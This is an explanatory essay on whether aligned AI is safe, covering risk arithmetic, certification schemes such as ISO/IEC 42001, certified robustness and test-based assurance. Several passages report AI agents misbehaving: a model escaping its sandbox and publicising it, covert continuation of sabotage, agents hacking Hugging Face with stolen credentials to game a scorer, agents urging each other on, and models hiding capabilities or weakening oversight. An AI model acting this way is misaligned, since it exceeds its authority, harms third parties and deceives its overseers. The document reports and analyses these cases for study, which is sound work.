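*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) calls the climbing analogy faulty because it presents the risk as one that adventurers choose. The paper instead compares the public to passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. The objection is fair about who bears the risk, since climbers agree to the climb and most people never agreed to the risk from AI. It doesn't affect Anthropic's reasoning about the size of the risk, because an excellent plane can also carry more people through worse weather.

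The reasoning is the same multiplication that a risk assessment uses. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Share of tasks with a harmful attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful attempts a year | 100 | 200 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 5% |
| Successful attempts a year | 1 | 10 |
| Harm from each success | $100,000 | $400,000 |
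| Expected harm a year | $100,000 | $4,000,000 |

The newer model makes a tenth as many harmful attempts per task, but people use it 20 times as much, its attempts succeed five times as often, and each success does four times the harm. The last three factors multiply to 400, and a tenth of that is 40, so the expected harm is 40 times as large. To keep the expected harm at $100,000, the developer would have to make attempts 400 times rarer instead of ten, or strengthen the safeguards until only 0.125% of attempts succeeded.

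Some of this growth comes from greater use, which also brings benefits. More people die in cars than in hot-air balloons, but this doesn't show that cars are the more dangerous way to travel. Dividing by the number of tasks adjusts for use. The older model does 10 cents of expected harm per task and the newer one 20 cents, so the newer model is also more dangerous per use. If its success rate and the harm per success had stayed the same, it would have done 1 cent of expected harm per task, and total expected harm would still have doubled. A claim that a better-aligned model carries more risk could mean that harm per task rose, or only that total harm did.

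Anthropic concludes that keeping its safeguards at the same standard is not enough. If it built a much more capable model with the same tendencies as Mythos Preview, it would probably rate the risk higher, so its work on reducing risk has to speed up. It sees no fundamental barrier to this at current and near-future levels of ability, but says success is "far from guaranteed".

The model occasionally ignores instructions or common sense to get past a technical obstacle, but this is mostly not a sign of a hidden plan. In the most striking cases, according to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, one earlier version escaped from a restricted environment and then publicised its success on public websites, and another shut down more evaluation jobs than a user had asked it to. Anthropic worries that, in an extreme case, a model that is still doing its assigned task might run an unmonitored copy of itself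 merely to get round a limit on how fast it can work.

Anthropic also found that the model was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses (two in a million). If the model gave a billion responses a year, there could still be up to 2,000 such cases, and the rate does not measure how serious each one would be.

Mythos Preview shows that alignment and risk can rise together, but it is not a clear example of an aligned system that is unsafe. "Best-aligned" only compares it with Anthropic's other models, and the company still rated the risk as very low. Anthropic later described Claude Opus 4.8 as having a similar alignment profile. The public can use Opus 4.8, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do to other people's software.

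It is also uncertain how much better aligned Mythos Preview is. Anthropic is only moderately confident that the model would not attempt any of the serious harms on its list, and less confident than it was about earlier models, partly because a more capable model might be better at hiding its tendencies. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe, the model did not sabotage research spontaneously. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors, and usually did so covertly. Part of the extra risk may therefore come from worse alignment in particular situations, not just from greater ability. The mountain guide analogy doesn't capture this possibility.

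### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to trick the scoring system.

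METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the work.

METR could reach this finding without knowing how much damage the agents had done. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach from the investigation, which left a serious gap in the evidence about how unsafe the agents had been but didn't affect whether they were misaligned. If the servers had contained only public files, the agents would have harmed almost nobody but would still have knowingly gone beyond their authority. Conversely, an agent that stayed on its assigned target but brought down a hospital's network through a fault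 nobody knew about would have done great harm without being misaligned.

One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, citing "huge ethical risks". Its decision may have spared Hugging Face a lot of trouble, but the agent still knew it had no permission to be there. METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

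OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials to the company's messaging platform. It says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The attack did not help the agents. Most already had the correct answer and continued because they assumed the scoring system would check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

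METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It judges them in the same way, scoring how far an agent knowingly went beyond its scope and what it did to avoid detection. An agent that quietly reads a forbidden file could score higher than one that wipes a database in a single reckless step. This scoring is reasonable for people who want to understand what agents are inclined to do, because the next agent with the same inclination may have a better opportunity to act on it, but an insurer setting a premium would need a different list.

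Authorised scope is a clear test when one person gives the orders, but it is less clear when agents also give each other assignments, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. METR notes that some agents may have taken these assignments as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, after which another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

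### Aligned one by one, harmful together

The agents at OpenAI were misaligned both individually and collectively. Großmann also claims that individually aligned agents can still form a harmful group. In one study Großmann cites, Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, using models that their developers had trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were better at reaching business goals, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. In another, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent a default opinion and found that conformity could drive a whole population to the opposite one. Tanav Singh Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could change the group's decision, even with identical models and instructions.

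Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't carry over to groups, but not that ideal alignment wouldn't. However, a simple example is enough to establish the general claim without an experiment.

Suppose 50 hospitals each use 100 packs of a painkiller a week, and each has an AI agent that orders supplies. The wholesaler has 10,000 packs, enough to supply all of them until its next delivery in two weeks. When a rumour of a shortage spreads, each hospital wants to be sure of its own supply, so its agent orders 400 packs, enough for four weeks. The first 25 orders empty the warehouse, and the other 25 hospitals get nothing. Every agent did what its hospital wanted. If the wholesaler had limited each order to 200 packs, no hospital would have run out.

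Retraining the agents to serve the interests of all 50 hospitals, so that each agent orders only its hospital's share, might work, but it is not the obvious remedy. Großmann replies that the problem would reappear one level up, for example when the 50 hospitals compete with hospitals abroad, so alignment would have to be established again at every level. That seems right, but it is also true of people. Sensible depositors can cause a bank run, and societies have dealt with that by insuring deposits rather than by changing depositors' character.

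Harm can also build up from acceptable answers to a single user. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who know how to attack familiar systems but then meet one built on software they have never seen. An aligned assistant might explain how the software is organised, help them read its logs and adapt some old code, all of which are common requests from programmers. Together, these answers may help the group succeed in an attack it would otherwise have abandoned. The assistant might refuse if it knew what the hackers were doing, but it may be unable to tell them apart from other customers.

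### Safe AI and moral AI

Since an AI can be aligned with a bad target, one might look for a better target, and the most ambitious is morality itself. A morally aligned AI would have plausibly ethical rules for judging nearly anything it might do, and those rules would actually steer its behaviour. A safe AI only has to avoid unduly harming or endangering people.

The insulting chatbot in the closed laboratory is safe but not moral. The opposite case would be an AI that runs drug trials and follows a moral theory in which only the total number of lives matters. If it calculated that a lethal experiment on 100 patients would save 10,000 other people, it would carry out the experiment. Some philosophers might defend that decision as moral, but the AI would be unsafe for the 100 patients.

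One could object that "unsafe" is no criticism of an AI that does the right thing. But people would have to be confident of four things before they relied on this: that the rules are the correct ones, that training has instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that its shortcuts give the right answer when a full calculation would take too long. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be

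0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. Few people would agree to the experiment on those odds. The plan to kill 100 patients is itself a reason to suspect that at least one of the four is false.

A ban on dangerous actions is hard to add to the moral rules. A ban on any action that might kill a patient would stop the dosing assistant from ever suggesting a dose. A ban on actions with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a patient is more reasonable, but it also fails in hard cases. Suppose an infection kills 20% of untreated patients and the only drug kills 1% of those who take it. Both options are above the threshold, so the ban gives no reason to prefer the drug. A workable rule has to compare harms as well as forbid them, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

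### What people would want on reflection

Defenders of alignment can reply that all these examples use bad targets. Suppose the target is instead what everyone affected would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. This target doesn't rest on false beliefs or leave anyone out, and it permits only harms that those people would accept, which rules out a tenfold overdose. On this view, a system that causes intolerable harm has missed its target, so alignment includes safety.

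The reply has some force. Premise 2 is only that a target *can* permit harm, and this one may not. But if alignment means aiming at the target, an aligned assistant still suggests dangerous doses when it misreads a unit or relies on an old record. If alignment means hitting the target, it has to include the drug database, the dose cap and the alertness of the pharmacists, so it guarantees safety only because it has been defined to include everything that safety depends on.

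Reflection may not produce a single answer either. When injuries fell among the hospital's adults but rose at the children's clinic, thoughtful, well-informed people could have disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Someone with authority would still have had to set a limit.

Another difficulty is that nobody today is in a position to say that a system does what humanity would want on reflection. People who call a system aligned mean that it follows instructions or a company's constitution, or that it did well in tests. If they then argue that the system is safe because it does what humanity would want on reflection, they have changed the meaning of "aligned" partway through. Khlaaf adds that even if developers choose values specifically to prevent harm, they still need a risk assessment, because complex systems can meet well-intentioned specifications and do damage in ways that nobody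 explored.

### Systems too powerful for outside safeguards

A different objection to the claim that misaligned systems can be safe is that a system far more capable than today's could get past every barrier. A misaligned system is safe only while something limits what it can do, such as a closed laboratory, a monitor or a lack of skill. If a system could overcome all such limits, people's safety would depend on its aims alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concludes that people should "stop AI development altogether" until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

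Recent events give the objection some support. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Anthropic knows of weaknesses in the monitors that check its models' work after the fact, but it believed Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them because the model didn't know about them and had no feedback to learn from. A safeguard that depends on a model's ignorance may not last long as models improve. In any case, Anthropic considers such monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions.

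Großmann also cites a mathematical result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether an action will cause harm. A guard can still prevent harm without deciding every case, by blocking any action it can't show to be harmless. This makes the system less useful, which a company under commercial pressure may not accept.

The invented figures for the newer model show what is at stake. If safeguards became useless and every harmful attempt succeeded, the expected harm would rise from $4 million a year to

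200 × $400,000 = $80,000,000

To get back to $100,000 through alignment alone, the rate of harmful attempts would have to fall from one in 100,000 tasks to at most one in 80 million. Even one attempt might be unacceptable if the system could do irreversible damage to the whole world.

The objection therefore succeeds for systems that no safeguard can hold once they exist. Such a system can't be both seriously misaligned and safe, so the lower left cell of the table is empty for systems of this kind. That doesn't make the cell empty for existing systems. CSIS notes that studies have not shown any deployed frontier model to have a durable objective that is incompatible with human safety, though in staged tests models have hidden their capabilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction. How long limits on access and ability will keep working depends on the pace of AI progress, which we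 can't determine from the meanings of the terms.

Even where alignment is necessary for safety, it isn't sufficient. A system perfectly aligned with a dictator would be a disaster for everyone else if no safeguard could stop it, and several such systems aligned with rival governments might be worse. Großmann also fears that people who wait for a complete solution to alignment will delay protections that are already needed.

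The institute's own proposal, a halt to development, relies on a safeguard outside the system. A system that is never built cannot do harm, so the halt, if it held, would protect people however badly aligned the system would have been.

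## What certification attests and how certified systems fail

Most people who rely on an AI system can't examine it themselves, so they have to trust somebody else's assessment. The hospital that bought the dosing assistant could not read the software company's code or watch its tests, so it relied on a certificate from an outside body. The certificate was genuine, and the examination behind it may have been thorough. Two years later, the assistant was still certified, and six patients a year were suffering serious injuries.

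### From standard to certificate

Certification is attestation by a third party, and ISO's (2020) vocabulary describes the steps that come before it. Someone collects material about the object and tests, inspects or audits it. A reviewer considers whether this work was suitable and adequate. Someone then decides whether the work has shown that the object meets the requirements, and the certification body issues its statement only after that decision. For the dosing assistant, an examiner might test it on 5,000 imaginary prescriptions, and a colleague might check that they included enough frail patients before anyone signed the certificate.

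A "specified requirement" is any stated need or expectation. It can be as detailed as "the screen shows every dose in milligrams" or as general as "the company manages its risks". A buyer can therefore learn very little from a sound certificate. ISO notes that the assurance a certificate conveys is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

A certificate usually involves several organisations. Anthropic (2025), for example, announced that it had a certificate for its management of AI. ISO and its sister body IEC wrote the standard, and Schellman Compliance, a private firm, issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman, attesting to its competence, impartiality and consistency as a certifier. ISO issues no certificates itself and does not allow anyone to use its logo in connection with certification.

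Accreditors are checked mostly by other accreditors. Their international body, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), took over the work of two older organisations on 1 January 2026 and runs an arrangement under which members recognise one another's accreditations.

None of these checks covers whether the requirements are the right ones. The accreditation board looks at how Schellman works, and Schellman looks at how Anthropic works. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, companies and auditors, considers this a serious gap. It says early management standards for AI standardise how organisations make decisions but "lack clear direction on what to solve for", which might be safety, efficiency or profit. The group wants governments to choose the objectives, because a standards committee has no mandate to decide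 what a society values. That seems right, although it leaves certifiers with little to work from until then.

Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and ISO says that one without accreditation may still be reputable. ISO (2025) published special rules for certifiers of AI management in July 2025, six months after Anthropic received its certificate. The rules include clauses on conflicts of interest, auditors' competence and how much time an audit should take.

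### Declarations, audits and licences

| Act | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The maker | A statement that its own product meets the requirements |
| Audit | The maker, a customer or an outside body | Findings on how far something meets the requirements |
| Certification | An independent body with no interest as a user | A certificate that something meets the requirements |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial |
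| Licence | A government authority | Permission to sell or operate |

An audit gathers evidence and need not lead to a certificate. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from a British government body on data ethics, separates compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended investigation of how a system works. "Audit" can mean either. In one kind of bias audit, for example, researchers send an employer two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. This test could reveal a problem that no standard covers, but there may be no agreed pass mark. A company that calls its hiring software "audited" might have run a test like this or had an accountant check its paperwork.

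Companies mix these terms on their websites. For example, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page has a list headed "Our accreditations" that includes certificates for managing information security and privacy, an auditor's examination of security controls, and a cloud-security listing whose badge reads "Self-Assessment". None of these is an accreditation in ISO's sense, and a hurried buyer could easily miss that OpenAI assessed itself for the last one.

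A licence differs from a certificate because the state issues it and it grants permission. CDEI notes that certification can be one step towards getting a licence. ISO counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users' interests, so a regulator's approval isn't certification in ISO's terms. Aviation authorities, though, call their approval of an aircraft design a "type certificate". If an approved aircraft turns out to be dangerous, the authority can ground it. A private certifier can only suspend or withdraw its certificate, which may not affect sales unless the law or customers require one.

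### What a certificate is about

Certifiers attest to products, processes, systems or persons, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF). For example, a safety mark on a kettle certifies a product, and a doctor's certificate of completed training certifies a person. The case study in *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, is a French scheme that certifies processes for AI. "Systems" here usually means management systems, which are an organisation's arrangements for controlling things such as quality, pollution or information security.

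A product standard can set a numerical limit. Hussain and colleagues describe a European standard for railway electronics that has four levels of stringency. The strictest level requires a rate of less than one hazardous failure per 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years of continuous running. An engineer can analyse a signalling device and conclude that it falls short. A management standard instead requires a company to have a procedure for deciding what failure rate it will tolerate, and to follow that procedure, so two companies with very different limits could both pass.

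Certifiers know that customers take certification of a company's management as proof that its product is good. NQA (2022), a certification body, forbids clients to put its management-system marks on a product and allows them on packaging only if it is clear that the management system is certified and the product isn't. Because a chatbot has no packaging, the mark appears on a web page beside the chatbot's name.

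### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known certificate in AI is for a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard ISO and IEC published in December 2023. According to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

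An auditor of the company that makes the dosing assistant would ask who is responsible for dangerous doses, request the risk assessment, and check a few complaints to see whether anyone acted on them. The auditor would not need to know whether 10 mg was the right dose.

Several leading developers say they hold the certificate. Anthropic has had it since January 2025. OpenAI says its management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models". Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists its cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app, and states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Microsoft has a certificate for its security assistant and for a service that lets customers use AI models, including OpenAI's. Amazon's cloud division also holds one.

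AWS describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certification more carefully than Microsoft does. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page says an independent party has validated that Amazon's cloud division is "taking proactive steps to manage risks", which is close to what the standard covers. Microsoft says the certificate demonstrates that the models and the assistant "prioritize responsible innovation", which presents a finding about the organisation as praise for its products.

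Four months after Anthropic received the certificate, a wrong setting began the eleven-month lapse in its biological-weapons filters. This was a failure of management, which the standard covers, but that doesn't mean Schellman made a mistake. A company can have a sensible procedure for monitoring its safeguards and still overlook one setting. Under the standard, the company is expected to respond when it finds the problem, as Anthropic did.

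On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, a certificate holder, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored signs that agents had escaped from their test environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The attack is well documented, but the claims about deception and recklessness are still allegations.

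OpenAI's page gives no date for its certificate, so the certificate may be newer than the attack. Even if it is older, it might not have covered what went wrong. The agents were running in a research environment, and California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but omits or removes them during training and experiments. The certificate is for the management of "products and models", which may or may not include that work, and a customer can't tell from the badge whether it does.

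In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google for wrongful death after his son killed himself. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into escalating delusions, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Google's page also omits the date the Gemini app came under the certificate. Whatever the date, an auditor who found Google's procedures in good order would have learned little about how Gemini responds to one distressed person over several weeks.

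### Certified robustness

Machine learning researchers also use "certified" to mean mathematically proven. An image-recognition program may change its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" when someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration within a stated range can change the answer. Anyone who follows the mathematics can check the proof, so no outside body has to issue a certificate.

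One common method is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most frequent answer. A slightly altered picture produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so an answer that wins by a wide margin will still win. If a share *p* of the noisy copies (more than half) gets the winning answer, no alteration smaller than *R* can change it, where

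R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, an answer that wins 99% of the copies is secure up to R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, while one that wins 60% is secure up to R = 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For 49% of the test pictures, the program gave the right answer and Cohen's team could prove that no alteration of size 0.5 or less would change it. By 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues had raised the figure to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. For the other 29%, either the program was wrong or the proof did not reach 0.5.

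An alteration of size 0.5 is tiny. Each picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly, the change to each number is

0.5 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

or about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The proof doesn't cover somebody who turns the picture upside down or puts a large sticker on a road sign. It is also statistical. The program estimates *p* from 100,000 noisy copies, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of error for each picture.

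In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues gave a comparable guarantee for filters on language models. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of nonsense to the end. Kumar's program deletes the last token (a word or part of a word), then the last two, up to a limit such as 20, and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request politely.

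The labels "certified robust" and "certified" can both apply to one product, but neither implies the other. A hospital might buy an X-ray reader that comes with a proof about tiny alterations to the image but that no outside body has examined. Another reader might have a medical certificate issued under a standard that doesn't cover such alterations.

### Why certified systems fail

The hospital's certificate failed because the standard for medical software didn't cover the hazard that mattered, which was staff paying less attention over time. The examiners could therefore have missed it even if they did everything right.

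American approvals of AI medical devices suggest how such gaps arise. Most of these devices reach the market through clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is a licence rather than a third-party certificate. The maker usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a trial on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 against FDA recall records. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement, and most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial.

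The 6.3% figure is not a rate of harm, because a recall can be as minor as a software correction and shows that somebody was still watching the device. But when a wrong measurement comes to light within months of approval, a trial on patients might have caught it earlier.

Sometimes the standard is adequate but the certificate doesn't cover what the buyer uses. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists its products against three security and privacy frameworks. ChatGPT Enterprise is in scope for all three but ChatGPT Business for only two, so a buyer who had heard only that "ChatGPT is certified" would need this table. The same problem can arise within one customer's site, as when the hospital's dose cap was off on a single ward.

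A certificate describes the system the examiners saw, so changes are a particular problem for software. A company that updates its product every month and is audited once a year will make about 11 of its 12 updates without an audit. ISO calls the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid "surveillance", but these take time and money, and a developer may replace its model between two of them.

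Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known example of regulators certifying a system without fully accounting for a change to it. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving a surface on the tail. The safety analysis that Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited that movement to 0.6 degrees, according to the *Seattle Times* (2019). Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights, but many FAA engineers didn't know. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

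The checking was also less independent than passengers might have supposed, because Boeing's own employees did much of it on the FAA's behalf under a long-standing delegation scheme. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what pilots must learn. As a result, manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. The FAA's "type certificate" is the state's own approval, so this was a failure of a licence. A more demanding private certifier might not have done better if it had received the same outdated analysis.

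Private certifiers are usually chosen and paid by the company they examine, so a company that is refused can try another certifier. Suppose each of ten certifiers has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad product, and their mistakes are independent. A company that keeps applying until one approves its product has about an 89% chance of success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A scheme can reduce this chance by making applicants disclose earlier refusals. Accreditation is meant to catch certifiers who approve products too easily, but it can do so only after someone notices them.

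In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security audits and certificates and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve's chief executive denied the allegations and called them "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable. The allegations concern information security rather than AI, but audits of AI management also depend heavily on documents that a company supplies.

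A manufacturer can deceive an honest certifier, as the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did. PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. To sell them in Europe, the company needed a certificate from an approved private body, and it had one from TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

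TÜV said PIP had deceived it too. TÜV had examined the design documents and the quality system, but it had not tested the implants or looked at the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers like TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Both rulings can be reasonable, since TÜV may have had no general duty to look for fraud and still have missed signs of it.

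An AI model that detects a test may behave better during it, even if everyone at the company is honest. Breast implants did not pose this problem, because an implant contains the same silicone whether or not an inspector is present.

### A good record without a certificate

Waymo's driverless taxis are evidence that a system can have a good safety record without a third-party certificate. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and federal law did not require an outside body to certify Waymo's driving software before it carried passengers. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

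Waymo made this comparison and chose the method, but it has published both the method and the data. The comparison is weaker for deaths. The American rate is roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over this distance, too few to support a firm comparison. Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses, which led the company to announce a software recall in December 2025.

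Waymo's cars have had outside checks. California requires permits for driverless taxis, and federal investigators can demand records and press for a recall. But the strongest evidence that the cars are safe is the miles they have driven, and a certificate would add little to that now. It would have been more useful before the cars carried passengers, when they had no such record.

### What a certificate does for a buyer

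The economic case for certification starts from a problem that George Akerlof described in 1970, with used cars as the example. Suppose half of the dosing assistants on sale are careful products, worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costing $70,000 to supply. The other half are careless ones, worth $20,000 and costing $10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value:

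0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $60,000

At that price the careful suppliers lose money, so they leave the market. Once hospitals realise that only the careless suppliers' products remain, they will pay at most $20,000.

A certificate can make the market work if careless suppliers can't get it. Suppose it costs a careful supplier $10,000 a year. The supplier could then charge $90,000, and both the supplier and the hospital would gain $10,000. But if a careless supplier can buy the same certificate for the same fee, hospitals again can't tell which suppliers are careful. The benefit depends on the certifier refusing careless suppliers, so a buyer might learn more from how often a certifier refuses applicants than from seeing its logo on a product.

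Certification also avoids duplicated work. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $50,000 examining the same assistant, the total would be $50 million. One examination at ten times the price would cost $500,000 and could be much more thorough. Each hospital would still have to check its own staff and records.

Even a certificate that doesn't cover the product can be useful. Bologa argues that ISO/IEC 42001 gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told Bologa that standards "gave us structure" for managing risk, security and privacy. A company that has to name the person responsible for an AI system may find that it hasn't assigned anyone. Bologa also warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, so if every customer demands a certificate, large companies could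 gain an advantage even though their products are no better.

CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) draws on conversations with experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. In these fields, certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because it needs agreed standards and methods of checking. The post notes that accidents are extremely rare in aviation and nuclear power, where safety concerns have led to binding rules. This is encouraging, but both industries also investigate accidents closely and spend heavily on engineering, so it is hard to say how much certification contributed. Because the rules are binding, the low accident rates also support compulsory schemes more than voluntary ones.

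The largest gain from a shared standard may come from the worst suppliers. Suppose five companies each sell dosing assistants to 200 hospitals, and two of the five haven't installed a dose cap. With the earlier estimates of 0.005 serious injuries a year from tenfold overdoses in a hospital with a cap and 0.1 in one without, the total is

600 × 0.005 + 400 × 0.1 = 43 serious injuries a year

If every hospital insisted on a certificate that required a cap, the total would fall to 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The three careful companies would not have to change anything.

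A shared minimum also has drawbacks. If all five companies install the same cap, they will all miss the same errors, such as a frail patient's tenfold overdose that looks like an ordinary dose. A company that built a better cap would get the same certificate and might not recover the expense. A standard with several levels, like the one for railway electronics, would let hospitals see which company had done more and pay it more.

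## Whether tests and proofs can support a claim of safety or alignment

A certificate needs evidence, and good evidence about an AI system is hard to get. Krueger pointed out that making a system aligned and knowing that it is aligned are separate problems. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* compares training a model to training a dog with treats. A dog that leaves the roast alone while its owner watches may have learned not to steal, or it may have learned only not to steal in front of people.

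Assurance, the work of establishing whether a system can be trusted, applies to safety as much as to alignment. A developer could build an aligned system and be unable to show that it is aligned, or build a misaligned one that everybody trusts. Krueger adds that methods of assurance may stop working as systems improve. A clever system could pretend to be aligned, and one designed by other AI systems might work so differently that people would need new methods to check it.

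### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the software company runs the dosing assistant on *n* imaginary prescriptions and sees no tenfold overdoses. If the true rate of such errors is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to rule out any rate that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about

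p = 3/n

A developer that has run 30,000 tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that its system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. At 10 million uses a year, that rate still allows 1,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests.

The examiners who tested the assistant on 5,000 prescriptions knew even less. If the hospital's estimate of one tenfold overdose in 50,000 suggestions was right, they had about a 10% chance of seeing one. If they saw none, they could promise the hospital only that there would be at most 120 such overdoses a year, while the hospital's estimate was four. To show that the rate is at most one in 50,000, they would need 150,000 tests without a tenfold overdose. An assistant with a true rate of one in 50,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing, so a system has to be much safer than the limit to be likely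 to pass.

Showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues similarly that a system that must learn from experience to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster needs millions of independent training examples. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure that Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers as an analogy for AI and not as a target. Showing that rate by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

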